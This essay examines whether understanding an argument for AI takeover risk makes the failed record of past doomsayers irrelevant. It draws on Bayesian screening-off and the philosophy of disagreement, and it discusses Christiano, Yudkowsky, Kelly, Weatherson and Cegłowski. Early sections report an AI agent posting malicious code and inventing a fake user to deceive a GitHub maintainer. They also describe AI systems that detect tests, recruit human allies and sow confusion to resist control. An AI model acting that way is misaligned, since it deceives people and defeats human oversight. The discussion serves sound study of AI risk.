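# Whether reading an AI risk argument makes the record of past doomsayers irrelevant

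## Two kinds of evidence about a warning, and what screening off means

Critics of people who warn of an AI catastrophe often point out that people have predicted the end of the world for centuries and it hasn't happened. One reply is that this record matters only to someone who hasn't looked at the argument for AI risk, and that anyone who has read it should judge the argument alone. Whether this reply is right depends on how evidence about a claim combines with evidence about the people who make it.

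Paul Christiano gave a warning of this kind in November 2026, when he opened the Hinton Lectures, a yearly public series in Toronto hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems with goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would fare about as well as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

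Christiano has given several estimates of the risk, and they do not all measure the same thing. In September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and added that the figures expressed his subjective belief and did not come from a precise model. In Toronto he said that a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. A few days later, when Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the coming year, he said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that his reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

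### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind the warning comes down to four premises:

1. AI systems are fast becoming more capable than people.
2. Training can give these systems aims that nobody intended.
3. Systems with such aims could escape correction.
4. Developers may not fix this in time.

If all four premises hold, there is a serious chance that people lose control of AI for good. The words "can", "could" and "may" matter because the argument supports a probability, not a certainty. A person can accept some premises and doubt others, so it helps to name them: capability, aims, correction and timing.

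Christiano supports the capability premise mainly by arguing that AI may soon do AI research by itself, with better systems building better systems. He describes the evidence as very uncertain, but thinks this loop might overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power. Six months of fully automated research could then bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. His forecast for full automation runs from several months to several years.

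The aims premise starts from the fact that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for scoring well. An agent trained this way could come to pursue goals that merely go along with high scores, and to hide what it does to achieve them. Christiano's example in Toronto was an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, in order to complete a task. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it invented a second user to argue that the request was reasonable. This is good evidence that an agent will deceive people to finish a task, but weaker evidence that it has lasting aims of its own, since it was still working on the task its testers had set.

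Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports two points about correction from the later lectures. AI systems can notice that someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use. A system resisting control could also recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame, making it hard for a government to step in.

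The timing premise is mostly about competition. Each company reasons that if it holds back, another will go ahead. Christiano also thinks the companies' security is too weak, so if a developer slowed down for safety, a rival might steal its methods and keep racing. He estimates that fixing the security alone would take months. Patel adds that Christiano gives no single current method better than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

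### Warners and their record

Here, a warner is anyone who publicly predicts a catastrophe, rightly or wrongly, and a hearer is anyone who receives the prediction and must decide how much to believe it. A hearer can work through the four premises, but can also set them aside and ask how such warnings have usually turned out.

The political scientist John Mueller prefers to look at how past warnings turned out. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) places AI at the end of a long line of false alarms. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought the world was moving toward a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Alarm about Japan, China and terrorism followed. The Vindicator, an American newspaper,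 observes in its editorial *Doomsday scenarios over AI should not be taken seriously* (2026) that predictions of doomsday have gripped the world for centuries.

Writers who argue this way rely on a base rate, which is how often something is true across a set of cases called the reference class. Here the base rate is the share of past doom warnings that proved right.

Such a rate is hard to work out, because Mueller gives examples but no count, and anyone who tried to count would need rules for scoring. The prime minister's warning is hard to score because the next war did come and killed tens of millions of people, but European civilization survived it. Warnings that give a probability are even harder to score. Mueller complains that people who now put the risk at 10% over a decade will be free to boast, if nothing happens, that they were 90% right. He has a point, because one quiet decade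 cannot refute them. Refuting them would take many such warnings, since about ten out of a hundred independent warnings at 10% should come true.

The choice of reference class is also open, because Christiano fits into several. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, judges people who work in AI by their own past predictions, most of which he considers wrong. That class would include the industry's optimists as well as its pessimists. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, wrote that Christiano's remarks would fit in on LessWrong, an online forum where many users think AI threatens extinction. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it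 safe. So he also belongs with experts who were fairly calm about a danger and then changed their minds, and there is no reason to expect their record to match that of religious prophets.

### First-order and higher-order evidence

First-order evidence bears on the claim itself. The four premises and the facts behind them are first-order evidence about an AI takeover. Higher-order evidence bears on how reliably someone, possibly oneself, has judged the first-order evidence.

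In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A person solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people worse at logic. Christensen thinks she now has evidence against her answer, even though the puzzle hasn't changed and her solution may be flawless. Weatherson doubts that this conclusion follows without a further principle, which he rejects.

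Philosophers do not agree on a definition of higher-order evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* acknowledges. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, separates two uses of the term, one for evidence about whether a way of responding to one's evidence is reliable and the other for evidence about which opinions one's evidence supports. The first use is the relevant one for warnings, because the record of past warners bears on AI only through what it suggests about the judgment of people who reach conclusions like Christiano's.

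Mueller's essay also contains the other kind of evidence. He points out that the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired, and he quotes a *New York Times* editorial for the view that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This is a claim about how societies behave, and it would be equally strong evidence if nobody had ever predicted a nuclear war. It counts directly against the timing premise of Christiano's argument, so a reader has to weigh it when judging that premise. The dispute over doomsayers concerns only the evidence about warners' judgment.

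### Screening off

To hold that reading an argument makes the warner's record irrelevant is to make a claim about screening off. The idea comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time*. Writing Pr(A | B) for the probability of A given B, Weatherson states Reichenbach's two conditions as follows. C screens off B from A when:

1. Pr(A | B) > Pr(A)
2. Pr(A | B and C) = Pr(A | C)

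The first condition means that B is evidence for A when B is the only information available. The second means that learning B doesn't change the probability of A for someone who already knows C.

Weatherson illustrates this with a detective. Let A be the claim that the suspect is guilty, B that her fingerprints were at the crime scene, and C that she was there when the crime took place. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt only because they are evidence that she was there. If the detective already knows she was there, neither finding her prints nor failing to find them is further evidence about her guilt. This differs from the drug case, where the new information casts doubt on the person's reasoning, because the prints are still good evidence that the suspect was there.

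Weatherson's second example, like the dispute over warners, begins with membership in a group. If a voter in the 2008 US presidential election comes from either Massachusetts or Alabama, learning that the state is Massachusetts makes a vote for Barack Obama much more likely. Yet in the polls Weatherson used, voters who supported abortion rights backed Obama at about the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. Once we know that the voter supported abortion rights, also learning the state barely changes the probability of a vote for Obama. Weatherson needed the polls to show this, because it doesn't follow from the definition of screening off.

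Screening off can also fail, or hold only in part. If the fingerprints were on the murder weapon, they would count against the suspect even after she admitted to being in the room. Muñoz (2018), in *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*, discusses a similar problem with testimony. Alice tells a listener what Bob told her, then shows the listener Bob's letter. Her word then normally adds nothing. It still adds something if the listener is unsure of having read the letter correctly, or if Alice has checked Bob's claim independently, as a newspaper may check a news agency's story before printing it. Similarly, someone who has read an argument can be unsure of having judged it correctly, or the record can carry information that the argument leaves out.

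### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

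odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Suppose one house in ten on an old street has lead pipes. A home test kit gives a positive result in 90% of houses with lead pipes and in 15% of houses without them, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 6. For a house on this street, a positive result raises the odds of lead pipes from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. On a street where half the houses have lead pipes, the same result raises the odds from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86%. The street is the reference class, and its base rate still matters a lot after the test.

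Now suppose a plumber opens the wall and sees beyond doubt that the pipe is lead. The street the house is on no longer matters, because seeing the pipe screens it off. In odds form, the street now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio depends on what one already knows. Learning that the house is on the street with more lead pipes would raise the odds of lead before the test or after a positive result, but not after the plumber has looked.

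### The question for a hearer

For Christiano's warning, let A be that an AI takeover happens, B that warnings like his have mostly failed, and C the content of his argument. For a hearer who knows only that he has issued a warning, B is evidence against A, so the inequality in Reichenbach's first condition is reversed: Pr(A | B) < Pr(A). The dispute is over the second condition. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky takes it to hold very nearly for a hearer who can follow the argument.

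Whether reading the argument makes the record irrelevant depends largely on what the hearer learns by reading it. Weatherson distinguishes a person's evidence from the fact that the person has judged it a certain way, and the same distinction applies here. A hearer who could see directly how good the argument was would be in the plumber's position, but one who gets only an impression that it is good, which might be mistaken, is closer to the householder with the test kit.

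The question is whether Pr(A | B and C) equals Pr(A | C) for real hearers. If it does, the record of past warners should no longer affect the belief of a hearer who has read the argument.

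## The view that an argument, once understood, replaces the speaker's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this view in 2007, in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. The essay explains why a speaker's standing matters much less once we have heard the speaker's reasons, and it is not about AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and is prominent among those who warn about them.

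A listener, Arthur, hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and thinks it 90% likely to be true. He hears an equally surprising claim about rocks from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, and thinks it 10% likely. Neither speaker offers any reasons. Arthur then hears two claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, and Arthur gives it 90%. Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith, and Arthur gives his claim 10%. Both David and Ernie say they have explained their claims as well as they could to anyone.

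Yudkowsky then separates authority from argument, which have seemed to work the same way so far, by supplying what was missing in each case. Barry and Charles both give full, equally good technical arguments, with references that check out. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials. David should remain much more credible than Ernie, but Barry should now be only slightly more credible than Charles. Credentials lose most of their value as evidence once the argument is available, but the reverse is not true.

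### From truth to argument to belief

Yudkowsky explains this asymmetry with a lawn sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When the sprinkler is on, the sidewalk is slippery with a probability of 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the probability of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Nobody could work this out from the figures 90% and 9% alone. One also has to know how the facts depend on each other, which Yudkowsky shows with arrows:

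- night → sprinkler → slippery sidewalk
- truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts tend to believe claims that have good arguments. Someone who knows only that an expert believes a claim can therefore infer that a good argument for it probably exists, and from this that the claim is probably true.

If a speaker responds only to the argument for a claim, her acceptance of the claim gives no further evidence to a hearer who already knows whether the argument is good. Suppose a geologist accepts nine in ten of the good arguments she meets and one in ten of the bad ones. If a hearer knows only that she accepts a claim, that is evidence that the argument is good, and so that the claim is true. But if the hearer already knows that the argument is good, she had a 90% chance of accepting the claim whether it is true or false, so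 the likelihood ratio is 1.

The record of past warners bears on the same last link. A long run of failed warnings suggests that bad arguments often convince warners, so a warning by itself is weak evidence that a good argument exists. In the geologist's case, this is like learning that she accepts six in ten bad arguments instead of one in ten. That rate matters a lot to someone who has only her word for a claim, but not to a hearer who knows that the argument is good. If the chain is right, the doomsayers' record is irrelevant to that hearer, and so are the speaker's credentials.

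Yudkowsky doesn't think a speaker's authority ever becomes completely irrelevant. The hearer must know enough to follow the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". Good authorities are also more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a hearer can't make up for a speaker's ignorance of it by listening to the evidence the speaker did consider. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. So he would trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading writer on Bayesian methods, than from himself. A good argument can overcome this small advantage. Because "algebra trumps authority", as he puts it, Yudkowsky once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

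These limits matter more for AI risk than for algebra, which a reader can check line by line. Christiano's premise about AI systems' aims depends on how training shapes what a system pursues, and people who have trained many models may have an intuition for this that most readers lack. The point about counterevidence also makes part of the record relevant again. If past warners were wrong mainly because they overlooked contrary facts, that is some reason to suspect that a new warner has too. A reader can't settle this from the warner's own argument and will learn more from the critics.

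### The principle applied to AI

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from January 2017, applies the principle to AI risk. Matthew Graves, a new staff writer, wrote it in reply to a skeptical talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* describes it as Graves's first piece for the institute's blog.

Graves concedes that a Bayesian should treat an idea's weird or crankish appearance as evidence against it. He imagines two people who both look vaguely like cranks. One expects UFOs to land in Greenland within a hundred years but can't give good arguments for it. The other expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, within the same period and gives good arguments for it. After hearing their arguments, Graves sees no need to put much weight on how the two looked at first. He adds that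 the field looks respectable anyway, and lists ten well-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

He also cites the Wright brothers. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights for that reason would have lost, and physics and engineering would have been better guides. The example is a little too convenient because we already know the outcome. Someone who bet against every would-be aviator of the nineteenth century would have won nearly every time. To do better, they would have had to tell the Wrights' engineering from everyone else's.

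More generally, Graves holds that an argument worth having should have a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false. One can call a man a clown as easily when he says that 2 + 2 = 4 as when he says that 2 + 2 = 5, but one can show that his claim implies 0 = 1 only in the second case. Graves is therefore suspicious of outside-view arguments, which judge a claim by the class it belongs to. If the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, the outside view would have counted against him as much as against anyone else who said so. Graves thinks predictably missing every "first" this way is acceptable when experiments are cheap, but fatal when they are expensive.

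He is right that a base rate can't pick out the one true claim in a class of false ones, but it can still set the starting odds, as the street did for the lead pipes. What MIRI says about testing also raises a difficulty. Graves places existential risks among the problems where people must rely most on abstract argument, because a full test could be a disaster. Someone who misjudged the Wrights' engineering could find out by watching them fly, but someone who misjudges the argument for AI risk may get no such correction in time. Her impression of the argument, always noisy, is therefore harder to check.

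Graves makes the argument easier to check by listing five propositions and saying that if he stopped believing any one of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that a system can grow in power without growing in benevolence. Another is that companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that maximize whatever objective they are given. A reader can look for evidence on each proposition without forming a view of Graves.

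### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have debated the closely related problem of how to respond when an equally able person with the same evidence reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Thomas Kelly (2006) calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equals in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He argues that once a person has thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's disagreement alone does not tend to make it irrational for her to keep her belief.

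One of his arguments is about double counting. Suppose a friend believes a hypothesis because of evidence we share. When she lists her reasons, she doesn't include her own belief, since it is just her response to the evidence. If I list the same evidence and then add "and my friend believes it", I seem to count the evidence twice. Her belief would be a useful stand-in for the evidence if I hadn't already seen it.

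Kelly compares this to an insurance company that charges teenage drivers more because they are more reckless as a group. He says that if the company had direct access to the facts about how recklessly a particular teenager drives, those facts would screen off her age, making it irrelevant. This example resembles the dispute over doomsayers more closely than peer disagreement does, because the insurer begins with a base rate for a class. Warning of disaster corresponds to being a teenager, and the quality of the argument corresponds to the actual driving. But the insurer in the example knows exactly how the teenager drives, and an insurer who had ridden with her only once would still want to know her age.

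Kelly also argues that how opinion happens to be distributed can be too accidental to matter. If a tyrant killed everyone who rejected a view, the resulting agreement would be no evidence for it. A believer should worry about how strong the reasons for dissent are, whether or not anyone is alive to give them. This point applies only partly to people who warn of catastrophe. The number of people who have predicted the end of the world may well be an accident of history, but a track record also includes how their predictions turned out.

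Even in this paper, Kelly thinks that what it is rational to believe typically depends on who has in fact weighed the evidence correctly, so a person who weighed it incorrectly can't defend her belief by saying that she examined the evidence. He also thinks people should give considerable weight to the views of those who have more evidence or have studied it more closely. He says outright that the double-counting argument isn't decisive.

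### Why Kelly changed his mind

Kelly's sequel to the first paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives more weight to what other people think. The example that best shows why is a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study. Her proof is sound, she recognizes that it is, and she is practically certain of the result. She then shows it to a colleague, who studies it very carefully and declares it unsound. She shows it to more colleagues, making sure that they don't influence each other, until the whole profession has rejected the proof.

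Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain. Her colleagues are wrong, but their verdict is still evidence, even though it is misleading. And if the verdict of the whole profession should lower her confidence, the verdict of the first colleague should lower it at least a bit. Otherwise she could leave each colleague's office as certain as she entered it, until she had ignored everybody.

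The earlier paper mostly emphasized who was right about the evidence. Kelly now stresses that the person who is right usually can't be sure that she is. If she gives a peer's view no weight, she is in effect treating it as certain that the peer made the mistake, and she can't be certain of that. He compares her to someone who weighs two job offers while drunk, whose reasoning might be flawless but who should still trust it less than she would sober. In a footnote, Kelly says this departs from his earlier skepticism about whether such higher-order evidence bears on the disputed claim itself.

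Kelly didn't fully adopt the rival Equal Weight View, which tells peers to split the difference. On that view, if one person gives a hypothesis 80% and the other 20%, both should move to 50%, whichever of them the evidence supported. Kelly finds it hard to believe that the evidence stops mattering once people have responded to it. On his Total Evidence View, the evidence and the opinions both count, in proportions that vary from case to case. Suppose friends split a restaurant bill and one of them calculates that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The others can more or less ignore her answer, however good she normally is at arithmetic.

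A large enough number of peers can outweigh the evidence, provided they formed their opinions independently. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. A student who believes something because her teacher does adds no evidence to the teacher's opinion. Similarly, a hundred failed prophecies that all derive from one religious text are weaker evidence about human judgment than a hundred that people reached separately. Agreement among AI researchers is likewise weaker evidence if they learned to worry from the same few books.

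Kelly's mathematician must lower her confidence somewhat even though she has a proof, which is about as strong as evidence gets. Christiano's argument supports only a probability, and people can reasonably doubt its premises, so a hearer who finds it convincing has more reason than the mathematician to allow for her own fallibility. But the doomsayers' record may not be the right evidence of that fallibility. The colleagues in Kelly's case had examined the proof itself, whereas most failed prophets never saw an argument about AI. Their failures are evidence about a hearer's judgment only to the extent that she was convinced in a similar way. A more useful record would cover people who read a detailed case for some catastrophe, found it persuasive, and turned out to be wrong.

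### Whether judgments screen off evidence

Weatherson examines the reverse of Yudkowsky's principle. A rational person judges from some evidence, E, that a claim is true. Let J be the fact that she has made this judgment. Other people who know that she is rational can treat J as evidence for the claim. She would be double counting if she added J to E, but she would also be wrong to ignore E. One solution, close to Yudkowsky's principle, is that E screens off J, so her judgment adds nothing for someone who already has E. Another is that J screens off E, so after making up her mind she should treat her judgment as the evidence and set E aside. Weatherson calls this second view Judgments Screen Evidence, or JSE.

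Put like that, JSE sounds strange, but Weatherson argues that several well-known theories need it:

- The Equal Weight View of disagreement needs it because two peers' opposing judgments may cancel out, but the original evidence would then break the tie unless the judgments had already replaced it.
- David Christensen's view that the drugged puzzle-solver has evidence against her answer needs it because the puzzle's premises still entail that answer. The drug can count against it only if all she has left to go on is her judgment that they do.
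- Andy Egan and Adam Elga describe a driver who usually picks the wrong road, even after second-guessing himself, and conclude that he should suspend judgment at an unfamiliar junction. Weatherson replies that if nine experts had told the driver to go left, he could still rely on them after agreeing with them, unless his own judgment had wiped out their testimony.
- Roger White argues that if the same evidence could make opposite beliefs rational, weighing it would be no better than taking a pill that produces a true or a false belief at random. Weatherson thinks the comparison works only if the evidence no longer counts once a person has made her judgment.

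One of his objections to JSE is that it leads to a regress:

1. A person judges on the basis of E that a claim is probably true. J is the fact that she made this judgment.
2. According to JSE, J screens off E, so J is now her evidence.
3. On the basis of J she makes a new judgment about the claim. J′ is the fact that she made this one.
4. By the same reasoning, J′ screens off J.
5. The process never ends, and she has no evidence left that some later judgment doesn't screen off.

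A defender of JSE could answer that the regress is harmless, because a rational person makes only judgments that she would still endorse after learning that she had made them. Weatherson's counterexample is someone who forecasts baseball games well but is slightly overconfident, and knows it. If the forecaster gives a team a probability of x, the rational probability for someone who knows only this is x + sin(2πx)/50. A forecast of 75% should therefore be lowered to 73%, but a forecast of 73% should itself be lowered to about 71%. Only forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% need no correction, so the defender has to say that only these three are rational. That can't be right, because a forecaster who knows that the home team is much stronger, and that stronger teams usually but not always win, should give it a high probability short of 100%.

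The defender could also say that J screens off E but nothing screens off J. Weatherson responds with the example of a woman who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. She also knows that she has made mistakes in simple sums, and that she greatly overestimates how likely she is to have made one. If she corrects for the mistakes, she should doubt that there are four pieces of fruit. If she then corrects for the overestimate, she should be fairly confident again. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop after the first correction. He thinks she should simply believe that there are four, because her evidence entails it.

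This is a strong objection to the idea that a judgment wholly replaces the evidence behind it. It doesn't show that evidence always screens off judgments, because both could count, as they do on Kelly's later view. Weatherson's example is also a very easy sum. He says that experience favors some modesty and deference on complicated questions with plausible and intricate arguments on each side, and AI risk is much more like those questions than like his sum.

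### Running the case backwards

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay liked its conclusion but found no support for it in the essay. The commenter wrote that rearranging some words would produce an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence.

For that to be true, the arrows would have to run from truth to expert belief and then to the argument. This can happen, for example, if a press officer who knows nothing about a subject writes the most persuasive case she can for whatever her company's chief scientist believes. Someone who already knows what the scientist believes learns nothing more about the truth from how persuasive her case is. So the commenter is right that probability theory doesn't determine which way the arrows run. Yudkowsky's diagram depends on the factual assumption that experts believe things because of the arguments for them, and he adds "In theory!" when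 he states it.

But swapping the words doesn't work where the assumption holds. The geologist who accepts one in ten bad arguments will believe some claims for bad reasons, and those claims are true less often than the ones she believes for good reasons. A hearer who knows her verdict can therefore still learn something by examining the argument. Her verdict would make that pointless only if she never misjudged an argument. Weatherson's regress is also an argument against a general rule that a person's judgment screens off her own evidence.

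But the regress concerns a person who has evidence and can respond to it rationally, so an expert's verdict could still screen off the argument for somebody else. A hearer who can't tell a good technical argument from a bad one learns nothing about its quality by reading it, so if she already has the expert's verdict, the argument adds nothing. Some philosophers would have her replace her own reasons entirely with the expert's belief, which they call preemption. Yudkowsky's principle gives her no reason to refuse, since he says that to a hearer like her the argument is only "mystical syllables", and whether she believes them depends a great deal on who is speaking.

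## The view that a record of failed warnings still counts

Maciej Cegłowski, whose talk Graves was answering for MIRI, thinks that finding an argument convincing shouldn't settle the matter. He gave the talk in Zagreb in October 2016. Its text, *Superintelligence* (2016), criticizes a book of the same title, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine could rapidly outgrow human intelligence and destroy us.

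Cegłowski imagines people in funny robes coming to the door to say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare for it. After questioning them for an hour, the householder finds their case ironclad and believes it more strongly than anything before. But the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the householder's experience suggests that they are a cult. Cegłowski calls judging the arguments on their merits the inside view, and judging by form and context the outside view. The visitors also have a brilliant argument for ignoring the householder's instincts, but Cegłowski counts that as part of the inside view too.

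He distrusts the inside view here because whether an argument persuades someone depends partly on the listener. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and he would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", and later recognized himself in what the blogger Scott Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness. Stories about superintelligence give him the same feeling. Many believers are extremely clever, but this doesn't reassure him, because clever people can win arguments even when they are wrong.

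An ironclad case is weak evidence for the UFO if a cult that recruits door to door would probably have such a case anyway. Groups with unconvincing arguments attract few members, so they knock on few doors. The householder is therefore likely to meet persuasive visitors even if there is no UFO.

Cegłowski also compares belief in superintelligence to a religion. The machine is as powerful as a god, and believers feel they must act now and need money. He counts four separate ways in which the belief offers immortality, including brain scans and a simulated afterlife. The power and urgency are weak evidence against the belief, because a true warning about a machine far more capable than people would include them too. The promise of immortality is more suspicious, because a warning could be true without it and people have always wanted to live forever, but none of Christiano's four premises depends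 on it. Other complaints in the talk, such as that believers see themselves as comic-book heroes, are about what the belief does to people and have little bearing on whether it is true.

Cegłowski doesn't reject the inside view altogether. He begins with the physicists who asked, before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Their analysis found a satisfactory margin of safety, and he thinks they could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. He also objects to the argument for AI risk itself, partly because he thinks intelligence doesn't guarantee control. His example is that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier.

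He least trusts long chains of abstract reasoning that no experiment can check, and in 2016 he put AI risk in that category. Ten years later, AI risk only partly fits it. Testers can watch an AI agent deceive people, as in the GitHub case that Christiano described, but they can't run a takeover to see whether it succeeds.

### Evidence about the person reasoning

Cegłowski's persuadability could affect what he believes about UFOs, even though it has nothing to do with them. David Christensen explains how in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), the source of the drug case that Weatherson discusses. In that case, a man has to work out what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that they put a drug in his coffee.

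The drug affects 80% of people. They feel normal and understand the puzzles but almost always get them wrong. The solver has seen videos of them defending absurd answers with extreme confidence. If the other 20% reason well, a person who knows only that he has taken the drug has about a 20% chance of being right. Christensen thinks the solver should become much less confident, just as a doctor should recheck a diagnosis after learning she has been awake for 36 hours.

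Even a correct proof doesn't obviously make the news about the drug irrelevant, because the solver has lost his usual grounds for trusting his judgment that the proof is sound. He could argue that Ferdinand can't be a bull, so his answer is right, so he must be one of the 20% whom the drug doesn't affect. But every step of this argument depends on reasoning that the drug may have damaged, and someone with a wrong answer could defend it in the same way and feel just as sure.

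The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Aisha, a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen, and knows that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her calculation happens to be correct, but it would be dogmatic of her to conclude from it that the altitude hasn't affected her. Some philosophers say that she must set the calculation aside when deciding how far to trust herself, a principle known as Independence. Similarly, someone who hears Christiano's argument can't use how sound it looks to her to estimate how likely she is to have misjudged it.

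Christensen thinks that even a perfect reasoner should respond to such evidence, because she too could receive misleading evidence that someone had drugged her. He admits the strange result that she would grasp the logic flawlessly and still be unable to believe what it supports. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to agree with Christensen about ordinary reasoners but not about ideal ones. Any evidence entails a truth of logic, including evidence that one's reasoning is unreliable.

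Maria Lasonen-Aarnio goes further and denies that such evidence should change the original belief. Suppose that Aisha's instruments entail that she has enough fuel. They still entail it after she has looked at her altitude, so suspending judgment would break the rule that people should believe what their evidence entails. One could add an exception to the rule, but then a new doubt could defeat the amended rule, and so on. Lasonen-Aarnio and several others argue that Aisha should stay confident that she has the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this.

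Those two beliefs are very uncomfortable to hold together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Horowitz's objection that Aisha could hold them on flight after flight, count each confident answer as a success, and take the resulting record as proof that she was never impaired. The objection seems right to many people because she would be using her suspect judgments as evidence of their own reliability. The case for some self-doubt is also much easier to make for ordinary reasoners, including the people who hear warnings about AI, than for ideal ones.

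Christensen's example doesn't settle how much self-doubt the record of doomsayers justifies. His solver knows that he drank the drugged coffee, how many people the drug affects, and that it ruins this kind of reasoning. A hearer who learns that past prophecies failed has no comparable information about herself. Christensen also notes that the force of the evidence depends on who receives it. A friend who knows all about the drug but hasn't taken it has no reason to doubt her own solution.

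The drug also differs from the record because it casts doubt on any answer the solver gives. If people are bad at judging arguments about catastrophe, that is a reason to distrust both those who accept Christiano's argument and those who reject it. This unreliability favors the skeptic only if people raise many more false alarms than they miss dangers. A list of failed warnings can't establish this, because it leaves out missed dangers.

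### One worry about coffee

One popular version of the argument from history holds that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. Taken literally, the argument fails, because a single case shows only what everybody already knew, that people have been wrong to worry at least once.

The record of failed warnings makes more sense as a reminder of other false alarms. Someone who hears about the warnings against coffee may think of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and conclude that people often worry about nothing. But people also worried too little about tobacco, lead in gasoline and OxyContin until each had done great harm. The reminder has force only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and nobody seems to have counted either.

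It also matters how the speaker found the example. A worry picked at random from history would be slight evidence about how worries usually turn out, but one that a skeptic went looking for is almost no evidence, because he could have found a false alarm even if most alarms had been justified. Coffee also isn't a very good example, because monarchs feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them did help organize the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

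People who warn about AI also argue from single examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. This is one mistaken denial, just as coffee is supposed to be one mistaken alarm. It refutes anyone who is completely certain that superintelligence is impossible, but few people are, and the rest can't learn from it how likely superintelligence is.

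### What people feared from earlier technologies

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has made a broader claim, that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. If that were true, the record would be long and bad. But people mostly feared something much smaller:

| Technology | What people feared | Did experts predict extinction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains | Speed and jolting would drive passengers mad | No known case |
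| Electricity | Overhead wires and alternating current would kill people | No known case |
| Large Hadron Collider | A black hole would swallow the Earth | No, physicists rejected the idea |
| Y2K computer bug | Banks, power grids and aircraft would fail | No known case |
| Nuclear power | Accidents would spread radiation | No known case |

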